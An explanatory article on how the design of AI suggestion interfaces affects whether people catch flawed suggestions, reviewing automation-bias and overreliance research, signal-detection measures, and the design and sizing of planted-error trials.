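# How suggestion interface design shapes what people accept from AI systems

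## How people come to accept flawed AI output

A suggestion interface is the part of a program that shows a person an AI system's suggestions and lets them accept, change or reject each one. A suggestion may be a sentence, a line of code, a diagnosis or an action such as sending an email. People accept many wrong suggestions. The number depends partly on how suggestions appear on the screen and what a person has to do to accept them.

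Suppose a programmer at an online shop is writing the rule that orders of 50 dollars or more ship free, and a coding assistant suggests `return total > 50`. The line should be `return total >= 50`, because the suggested version charges shipping to a customer who spends exactly 50 dollars. The assistant can present the same wrong line in quite different ways.

An inline code suggestion appears as grey text at the cursor, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab. This is fast, but the programmer has nothing to compare the line with, so catching an error such as a missing equals sign means closely reading code that already looks finished.

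The assistant can instead list three candidates, meaning alternative suggestions for the same task: `total > 50`, `total >= 50` and `total > 49`, say. Now the differences between them point straight at the boundary. (If all three share the fault, the list gives no hint of it, and the programmer may come away feeling that they made a considered choice.)

Another option is to show a confidence score, such as "62%", beside the line. This helps if scores tend to be lower on wrong lines than on right ones and the programmer pays attention to them.

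A coding assistant can withhold a suggested line of code until the programmer answers a question about what the code should do, such as whether an order of exactly 50 dollars should ship free. The programmer can then check the line against their answer. A step that makes a person think before accepting is called a cognitive forcing function. This one adds a few seconds to every suggestion, including the correct ones.

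These are the four main families of design, and a product can mix them. Two of them were already standard advice in 2019, when Apple, Google and Microsoft each published guidelines for AI products. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, merged the three sets into 194 statements, of which 11 concerned offering multiple options and 9 concerned confidence. The advice rested on little testing of whether it helps users catch more errors. Apple gave no references or data, and Microsoft, in its user study, asked practitioners whether the guidelines were clear and applicable.

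### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. The same person can do both, so a high catch rate (the share of flawed suggestions that people reject or correct) doesn't prove good judgement, because someone who rejects every suggestion has a perfect catch rate. The definitions also assume that a suggestion is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, that both assumptions often fail for generative AI. For example, a forty-line function may be correct except for one comparison sign.

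Both errors occurred with automation long before language models. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

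The term "automation bias" comes from cockpit research. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator study, led by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% complied despite contrary evidence from their instruments, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. *Automation Bias*, a later study of airline-style cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system gave no alert. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence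 against it, as when they accept the faulty shipping rule.

People can rely too heavily on an automated aid even when they know it can be wrong. In an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew a simplified flight simulator, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

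Blind faith does not explain this much compliance, because participants underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Across all 100 events, students who had the aid responded correctly 88.67 times on average, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid improved performance overall but worsened it when the aid failed, a pattern that makes automation bias hard to notice for the people affected.

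Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 more students. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the display had no effect, nor did training people that they must verify or giving them a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. The "Verify" result suggests that the standing notice that AI can make mistakes, which is a similar reminder, may not help either.

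The remaining experiments used written scenarios instead of the simulator. Students read that a computer recommended one thing and the gauges indicated another, with the reliability of each stated, and chose what to do. They no longer preferred the computer, and in the aircraft scenario they followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that the simulator pilots had mostly not looked at the gauges, rather than looked and discounted them. Jovchevski and colleagues call it "weak" automation bias when people don't look at the contrary evidence, and "strong" when they see it and follow the system anyway. Showing people the evidence can correct the weak kind but does nothing for the strong kind. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly think the word "over-reliance" hides a variety of causes and leads organisations to retrain staff when the cause may lie elsewhere.

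### Habit or calculation

Why would a competent person not look? There are two main answers in the literature, and they lead to different interfaces.

One explanation is that people accept AI output through a fast heuristic judgement. This builds on dual-process theory, which holds that people have a quick, automatic mode of reasoning and a slow, effortful one, and mostly use the quick one. A fluent answer from a usually reliable source feels right, so people don't reason through it slowly. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the result "cognitive surrender". In three experiments with 1,372 participants, they used puzzles in which the first answer to come to mind tends to be wrong, and found that access to an AI system raised people's confidence even when it led them into errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests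 that fluency may also lower how much people feel they need to know before answering. Across five experiments, access to advice that was usually wrong almost eliminated "I don't know" responses.

A rival account is that people choose not to check AI output because checking often isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the time and effort needed to check a suggestion against the benefit of a right answer. If reading the AI system's explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will often skip the explanation.

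Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put this into a formal model with no bias in it at all. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI system is right, $s$ the effort a worker spends on checking, $\phi(s)$ the chance that this effort exposes an error, $C(s)$ its cost, and $V$ what the worker gains on average by redoing the task once an error has come to light. The net return on checking is then

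$(1-p)\,V\,\phi(s) - C(s)$

and the worker picks the $s$ that makes this largest. If even the first moment of checking costs more than it returns, the best choice is $s = 0$, which means accepting unread. Notice what happens as the system improves. Raise $p$ from 0.65 to 0.95 and the term $(1-p)$ falls from 0.35 to 0.05, so the same check is worth a seventh of what it was. Better models give people good reason to stop looking, and the errors that remain meet less scrutiny.

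The model also separates the worker's interest from the employer's. In Huang and colleagues' example, getting the task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer counts only 30% of the worker's effort against that benefit. The employer therefore wants more checking than it makes sense for the worker to do. Small differences in skill at spotting errors can also lead to an abrupt switch from checking to not checking.

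The heuristic account implies that interfaces should interrupt people, for example with a question or a delay, because people accept output before they start to deliberate. Inline suggestions should be the riskiest format, since people can accept them out of habit with one keystroke. Showing candidates that visibly disagree should help by making the answer look less finished. Explanations may well backfire. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cited sources, which make an answer easier to verify, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete.

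If people decide whether to check AI output by weighing the effort against the benefit, designers should make checking easier or make errors matter more to the person checking. Showing three suggestions helps only if comparing them takes less work than examining one. A confidence score shows people where checking is most worthwhile, but they will then stop checking where the score is high, and errors with high scores will get through. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing functions in the same terms, as a way to make effortful thought compulsory. On that interpretation, we would expect people to look for the easiest way to get past them.

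The evidence is mixed on whether people accept AI output by reflex or after weighing the effort of checking it against the reward for being right. In five maze-solving experiments with 731 participants in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance fell when explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more, which is hard to explain if acceptance is pure reflex. But when Shaw and Nave offered payment and feedback for each item, faulty AI answers still lowered accuracy, though the payment may have been too small. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that people weigh effort against reward, because they should then at least discount a source they have learned to distrust. Participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its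 advice on 61% of final trials.

The two accounts are probably closer than they look. Nobody can work out whether a line of code deserves a check without starting to check it, so people have to weigh the decision using cues, such as how polished the line looks, how often the assistant has been right lately, and how much the result matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves describe the weighing as subconscious. On this view, people use heuristics to reduce the effort of checking, and the heuristics fail when the cues are misleading. If so, some overreliance will remain under any design, and it will be reasonable. Someone who is right 60% of the time should take advice that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

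### Do people and AI do better together?

On average, a person working with an AI system does worse than the better of the two alone. If people accepted right suggestions and rejected wrong ones, the combination would outperform both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Combinations outperformed people working alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, meaning that the averages differed by 0.64 standard deviations. But they fell short of the better of the person or the AI system alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

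In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, so most of their evidence is about suggestion interfaces. When people were better than the AI system at a task, the combination outperformed both (an effect size of 0.46), but when the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the AI system alone (an effect size of 0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks and found both results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to defer to the AI system.

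The shortfall in the hotel result comes from underreliance, though it is easy to mistake for overreliance. People scored 69%, but would have scored 73% by accepting every suggestion, including the flawed ones. They must therefore have overridden right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The same is true whenever the AI system is more accurate than the person and the two together score below the AI system alone. Overreliance lowers performance relative to what the person could have managed alone.

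Showing the system's confidence and showing an explanation are both popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Results varied greatly between experiments, however, and an average near zero can include some designs that help and others that hurt.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers carried out small audits. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 results, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that allow a comparison with the better performer, combinations again fell short, by 0.35. The confidence intervals for the 2024 and 2026 shortfalls overlap considerably, so the results don't show that the shortfall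 has grown. In the new set, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work between person and AI system was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

### The interface as a means of oversight

Organisations and governments count on human review to limit harm from AI systems, and overreliance makes that review less effective. Jovchevski and colleagues give an example from the 2003 Iraq War, when the US Army's Patriot missile system classified friendly aircraft as threats. Operators accepted the classification even though they had seen that the system was unreliable, and three aircrew died.

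An interface can change how many errors users catch, even when the model stays the same. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of every 100 suggestions wrong and its users catch 40% of the errors, so six get through. If a new interface raises the catch rate to 70%, only three get through, the same number as if the model's error rate had been halved under the old interface. A team that buys its model from someone else often has no other way to reduce the number of errors that get through.

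Interface design can change how often people accept AI advice without helping them judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting the same kind of AI advice, some much richer than others. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. With the richer interfaces, people agreed with the AI system more often, whether it was right or wrong, and got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

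## Measuring whether an interface helps people catch errors

People can raise their catch rate just by rejecting more suggestions, so designers need to measure how people treat correct suggestions as well as flawed ones:

$\text{catch rate} = \dfrac{\text{flawed suggestions that people reject or correct}}{\text{all flawed suggestions}}$

$\text{sound-acceptance rate} = \dfrac{\text{correct suggestions that people accept}}{\text{all correct suggestions}}$

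The overreliance rate is one minus the catch rate, and the underreliance rate is one minus the sound-acceptance rate.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them flawed, and a team tests three interfaces for showing them. Accuracy, in the last column, is the share of all 1,000 suggestions that people handle correctly, by accepting a correct one or catching a flawed one.

| Interface | Correct suggestions accepted (of 900) | Flawed suggestions caught (of 100) | Acceptance rate | Accuracy |
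|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 (95%) | 30 (30%) | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| B | 720 (80%) | 60 (60%) | 76% | 78% |
| C | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 85% | 87% |

Interface A has the highest accuracy, although its users accepted 70 flawed suggestions and the users of B and C accepted only 40. Correct suggestions outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so accuracy depends mostly on how often people accept the correct ones. Someone who accepted all 1,000 suggestions without reading them would score 90%, which is higher than the score for any interface in the table.

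The acceptance rate is also a poor guide to whether people catch errors. C's users accept 85% of suggestions and catch 60 errors, while someone who accepted 85% at random would catch about 15. Usage data from products often contain little besides the acceptance rate, because nobody has marked which suggestions were wrong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they set out to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI system, but neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance.

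### Discrimination and wariness

B and C have the same catch rate, but B's users reject twice as many correct suggestions. To see whether an interface has improved people's judgement or only made them warier, we can use signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise.

Suppose a person forms an impression of how sound each suggestion is. Correct suggestions look better on average, but some flawed ones look better than some correct ones. The person accepts every suggestion that looks better than some cutoff. A warier person sets a higher cutoff, and so catches more errors but also rejects more correct suggestions. Better discrimination means that the impressions of correct and flawed suggestions lie further apart. The usual measure of discrimination is $d'$ (read "d-prime"), which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in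 Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A person with a $d'$ of zero cannot tell correct suggestions from flawed ones.

We can't observe impressions, but we can work out the distance from the two rates:

$d' = z(\text{sound-acceptance rate}) - z(\text{overreliance rate})$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Half of the curve lies below its average, so $z(0.5) = 0$, and 95% of it lies below a point 1.64 standard deviations above the average, so $z(0.95) = 1.64$. For the three interfaces:

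- A: $z(0.95) - z(0.70) = 1.64 - 0.52 = 1.12$
- B: $z(0.80) - z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09$
- C: $z(0.90) - z(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53$

Users of A and B are about equally good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. If A's users became cautious enough to catch 60% of errors, the model predicts that they would accept 81% of correct suggestions, which is almost exactly what B's users do. So B has made people warier, but only C has helped them tell right from wrong. In an experiment on pricing used cars, displays had the opposite effect to B's, making people stick more closely to the system's estimates without helping them tell good estimates from bad ones.

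A second formula gives the general leaning, usually called the response bias or criterion:

$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{sound-acceptance rate}) + z(\text{overreliance rate})\,]$

Negative values of $c$ mean that people lean towards accepting. The value is −1.08 for A, −0.29 for B and −0.51 for C. Anyone comparing papers should check the sign convention, because some researchers count an accepted correct suggestion as the "hit" and others count a caught error. This choice reverses the sign of $c$ but doesn't change $d'$.

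Making people warier can still be worthwhile. B's users catch 30 more errors than A's but also reject 135 more correct suggestions, so B is better if a missed error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a rejected correct suggestion. That may well be true for drug doses but probably isn't for the wording of an email. C's users also catch 30 more errors than A's but reject only 45 more correct suggestions, so C is better than A if a missed error does more than 1.5 times as much harm, and it is better than B whatever the ratio.

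Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, give the general rule for how wary a person should be. Simplified a little, it is

$\beta^* = \dfrac{\text{share of suggestions that are correct}}{\text{share that are flawed}} \times \dfrac{\text{cost of rejecting a correct one}}{\text{cost of accepting a flawed one}}$

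Here $\beta^*$ is how many times more likely a flawed suggestion must be than a correct one to produce a given impression before rejecting is the better choice. If one suggestion in ten is flawed and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct suggestion, $\beta^*$ is nine, so people should reject only on strong evidence. It falls to one, a neutral cutoff, when missing an error is nine times as bad. Peh and colleagues recommend that tests include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that people who doubt everything make mistakes too.

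Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same division for human oversight in general. The division is useful because poor discrimination and a poor cutoff need different fixes. If $d'$ is low, people may not be able to see the evidence, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the causes. If $d'$ is decent but people accept nearly everything, the team should look at what discourages them from rejecting suggestions.

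A person who catches all four planted errors has an overreliance rate of zero, and $z(0)$ is minus infinity, so $d'$ has no finite value. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number shown, which gives a rate of 0.5/5, or 0.10. Pooling everyone's answers avoids most of these zeros, but if people differ in how wary they are, the pooled $d'$ is lower than that of a typical individual.

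In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI system contradicted their own answer, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. By the formulas above, that is a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, so people only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones and strongly favoured their own. These figures leave out the many cases in which people accept a suggestion because it matches what they already thought.

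### Rival definitions of reliance

Researchers disagree about whether to count those matching cases. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of all wrong AI decisions that the person ends up agreeing with, which is the definition used here. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asks people for an answer before they see the AI system's, excludes cases where the two agree, and counts only switches to a wrong prediction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that we can't infer someone relied on the AI system if they already had the same answer.

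The choice of definition can change the result a great deal. Suppose a person sees 100 flawed suggestions. In 40 cases they had already made the same mistake, and they keep their answer. In the other 60 their own answer was right, but they switch to the flawed suggestion 15 times. Overreliance is then 55% by the broad definition, which counts every flawed suggestion they end up agreeing with (55 of 100), and 25% by the narrow one, which counts only switches away from a right answer (15 of 60).

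Schemmer and colleagues built a pair of measures on first answers in 2023, and about half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed now use them:

$\text{relative AI reliance} = \dfrac{\text{wrong first answers that people change to match correct advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that meet correct advice}}$

$\text{relative self-reliance} = \dfrac{\text{right first answers that people keep against wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that meet wrong advice}}$

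In the example, relative self-reliance is 45 out of 60, or 75%.

These measures are good for finding out how the AI system affected someone's judgement, but they are less suited to comparing interfaces, because asking people to answer first is itself a cognitive forcing function. A programmer who has already typed the shipping rule is no longer using grey text at the cursor. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments asked for a first answer, so most of this evidence comes from people who had to think before they saw the suggestion. For an inline suggestion, it is better to use the broad definition, because the customer is wrongly charged for shipping whether or not the programmer would have written the faulty line anyway. It is also better to add a control group that works without AI, to show how often people make the same mistakes unaided.

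Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a deeper objection. Counting every accepted error as overreliance treats a reasonable bet that happened to lose as a mistake. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI system when it disagrees with the person, and compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. People overrely only if their level is higher than the ideal one. Guo and colleagues then split the points that people lose into two parts:

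$\text{reliance loss} = \dfrac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \dfrac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$

$B$ is the participants' score, and $R$ is the ideal decision-maker's score. $R_\varnothing$ is the score from always following the person or always following the AI system, whichever is higher. $R^m$ is the score the ideal decision-maker would get if they had to follow the AI system exactly as often as the participants did, but could choose when.

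Suppose the participants score 79, the ideal decision-maker 90, the better of the person alone and the AI system alone 80, and the ideal decision-maker with the participants' reliance level 88. The reliance loss is 2/10 and the discrimination loss is 9/10. Persuading these participants to follow the AI system more or less often would improve their score very little, because they follow it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate the system is may help when they misjudge its overall accuracy, and that forcing functions, incentives or better displays may help when they misjudge individual cases. The method requires participants' initial answers and a model of the ideal decision-maker, so a product team will usually find $d'$ more practical.

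### Running a planted-error trial

All of these measures require knowing which suggestions are flawed. In ordinary use nobody knows this, so researchers plant errors. Suppose the online shop wants to know whether programmers catch more errors when the assistant asks a question before showing a line of code than when the line appears as plain grey text.

The team starts by collecting tasks with known answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides a good model. Its 2,784 participants looked at tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Experts had established the right values, and the researchers wrote the wrong ones by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same material. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and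 about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the reporting rules. Because the overall catch rate depends heavily on the mix of errors, the shop should plant the kinds its assistant makes, in about the same proportions. Some flaws have no known answer until the team decides on one. For example, Langer and colleagues note that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

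Asking the AI system to make the errors itself may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a current commercial model to state a falsehood about the task materials, it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plan to plant an error. They now insert the error with code after the model writes its draft. In their tests, the model also corrected every error in all 15 runs when given a faulty draft and the source. A participant using a second AI system could therefore score perfectly without reading anything, so the shop should block other assistants or at least log their use.

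A study also needs a rule for what counts as a catch, because people can reject a suggestion without noticing its error. A programmer might reject the faulty `total > 50` because of the variable name, then type the same comparison with a different name. The software should record the finished line as well as the keystroke that rejected the suggestion.

The team then randomly assigns each programmer to one of the two interfaces. This requires more participants than having everyone try both, but it prevents people who have just spotted a planted error in one interface from carrying their suspicion over to the other. Both groups should see the same suggestions in shuffled order, and the software should log that order. Beck and colleagues' tool did not log it, so they could not check whether the order mattered.

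The share of flawed suggestions in a test should be close to the share in real use, because people look less hard for things they rarely find. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of them, and they missed fewer as the share rose. A majority vote among seven students did even worse than one student, because most of them made the same mistake. The students weren't shown AI suggestions, but there is no obvious reason why people reviewing AI output would behave differently.

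Practice examples matter for the same reason. In a field experiment with 290 people on a labelling app, Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous cells among the images that came with feedback, while keeping it at 20% among the unlabelled images. People who saw cancerous cells in half of their feedback images missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms than people who saw them in 20%. A tutorial in which half the suggestions are wrong would probably make the shop's programmers warier too. In *Bias in the Loop*, four of the seven tables that counted towards the score contained an error, so participants probably caught a larger share of errors than they would in a job where errors are rare.

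Incentives are harder to get right. Higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. Researchers have little established practice to follow. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments with paid online workers. Of the 88 papers that broke down the payment, 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus, and most papers did not explain how the amounts were chosen. A bonus for accuracy also gives people little reason to check suggestions when errors are rare. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, a participant who accepts all of them is 90%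 accurate without doing any work. It would be better to deduct money for missed errors and for rejected correct suggestions, in proportion to the harm each does in real life.

Finally, the shop has to decide who takes part. Lay people are plentiful and cheap to recruit, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on them. But they may miss an error because they don't know the subject, which no interface will fix. In *Bias in the Loop*, only 21% of participants recognised that a figure in one table was correct, because doing so took knowledge of carbon accounting. Experts are scarce, so researchers tend to ask each one to judge many cases. Berger and colleagues used a dataset on judging news headlines that had 241 participants and 40 headlines, and one on colonoscopy in which ten specialists judged 504 cases each.

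### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the shop expects programmers to catch 20% of errors with grey text and hopes for 35% with the question. Each programmer sees ten suggestions, one of them flawed. Call the two catch rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $\bar p$. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

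$n = \dfrac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$

With $p_1 = 0.20$, $p_2 = 0.35$ and $\bar p = 0.275$, the numerator is $(1.96 \times 0.631 + 0.84 \times 0.622)^2$, or about 3.10. Dividing by $0.15^2$ gives about 138 people per group, or 276 in all. Detecting a smaller improvement, such as a rise from 20% to 25%, would take many more people, about 1,094 per group.

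The experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis had 309 participants on average. That is enough to detect a 15-point rise in the rate at which people catch errors if there are two groups and each participant sees one error, but it is too few for the many experiments that compare four or more conditions.

The calculation covers only the catch rate, which could rise just because people are warier of all suggestions. To show that people are better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, the shop must test the difference in $d'$. If people accept 90% of correct suggestions with either interface, 138 people per group would give that test a power of, at best, a little over 70%, so recruiting more would be sensible.

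Planting several errors per person reduces the number of people needed, though by less than one might hope, since a careful person tends to catch all of them and a careless one none. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect,

$1 + (m - 1)\rho$

where $m$ is the number of planted errors per person and $\rho$ is how strongly one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With five errors each and a $\rho$ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The shop then needs $138 \times 1.8$, or about 248, judgements of flawed suggestions per group, which 50 people can provide. Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier data, and on that basis calculated that they needed at least 2,750 participants.

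At a realistic error rate of one in ten, each person has to review 50 suggestions to see five errors, and may have stopped paying attention by the fiftieth.

### Long sessions

Runs of that length are common in this field. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) list well-known experiments that found overreliance after giving each person between 20 and 50 tasks. They ask whether the long runs produced the result. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and name each person's profession with help from an AI prediction. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction per block, so the researchers could track overreliance as the work went on. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others took a break of at least an hour between blocks.

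Overall, overreliance rose as people went on. Among those who worked in a single sitting, it grew by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last, while the time they spent on each biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. This looks like complacency. If tiredness were the cause, short sessions should have prevented the rise, but they did not clearly do so. Overreliance was no lower among people who worked in short sessions. Within that group, it rose over time for those who saw explanations and fell slightly for those who did not.

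Zhang and colleagues concluded that the question was still open. Perhaps people come to trust any system they use for a while, regardless of how the work is divided. Short sessions may also have been a poor remedy, since participants complained about how many there were. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later paper from the same researchers, reports that overreliance increased even with short interactions spread over a longer period. That claim is stronger than the data support, because 47 people were divided among four conditions and one of the two short-session conditions showed the opposite trend.

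The length of a trial should match the job. A doctor who consults an AI system twice a day should not be tested on 50 cases in a row. A programmer may see hundreds of suggestions in a day, so a trial of ten would make the interface look better than it is. Researchers should spread the planted errors over the whole session and report the catch rate early and late in the session as well as the average.

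### Reviewers' attitudes to AI

The reviewer can matter more than the interface. *Bias in the Loop* tested three changes to the task by random assignment. One was the bonus. Another was whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong, which had no noticeable effect on how people treated the next seven. The third required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. Those participants marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Making rejection more laborious mostly shifted people towards accepting.

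The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI and automation, which the researchers did not vary. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about these attitudes. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views.

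Participants were not assigned their attitudes, so something that goes along with scepticism, such as experience of checking figures, could explain part of the difference between sceptics and enthusiasts. The high error rate also favoured sceptics. With four of the seven scored figures wrong, rejecting every figure would have scored 57% and accepting every figure 43%. Sceptics rejected more correct figures than enthusiasts did, so some of their advantage probably came from general wariness, which would lower their accuracy in a job where nine suggestions in ten are right.

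Even so, the finding affects how to run a trial. Random assignment spreads enthusiasts and sceptics evenly on average, so the comparison between interfaces stays fair. Comparing a team that has the new interface with one that has the old doesn't ensure that balance, and a catch rate measured on volunteers may not hold for everybody else. The shop can ask about attitudes beforehand, which takes a few minutes per person, and randomise separately among enthusiasts and sceptics. It should also hesitate to test the interface on the people who built it. Beck and colleagues raise the same concern about AI researchers, who tend to like AI more than most people do and may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems.

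## Showing one suggestion in place

Inline suggestions, like the grey `> 50` in the shop's code, usually appear when a person pauses, and they disappear if the person types something else instead of pressing Tab. Email programs and word processors work the same way. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most common way AI suggestions get into people's writing.

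Accepting the line takes one keystroke whether it is right or wrong. Checking it requires working out what it would do with an order of exactly 50 dollars, and fixing it requires accepting it, moving the cursor back and typing the missing sign. This extra work may matter, since Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when they had to type a correction for every figure they rejected. Many writing tools make accepting even easier by letting people accept a whole batch of suggestions at once, which *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes as the usual commercial design.

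The timing of a suggestion also matters. Bhat and colleagues used a writing tool that showed a suggestion after about two seconds without typing, when people are often working out what to say next. One writer told them, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The same writer tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

Three features of this design could each make people worse at catching errors. The suggestion appears without the person asking for it, it is the only one shown, and it already sits where the person's own work would go. Products tend to combine all three, and researchers have rarely varied them one at a time, but a few comparisons come close to doing so.

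### Advice that nobody requested

The best evidence on unrequested advice comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, in which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little text online describes such details, so the language model that supplied the advice nearly always answered incorrectly. Participants could always say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

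In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI system declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates of declining were 44% and 3%. The third experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those who weren't paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although the share of correct answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it.

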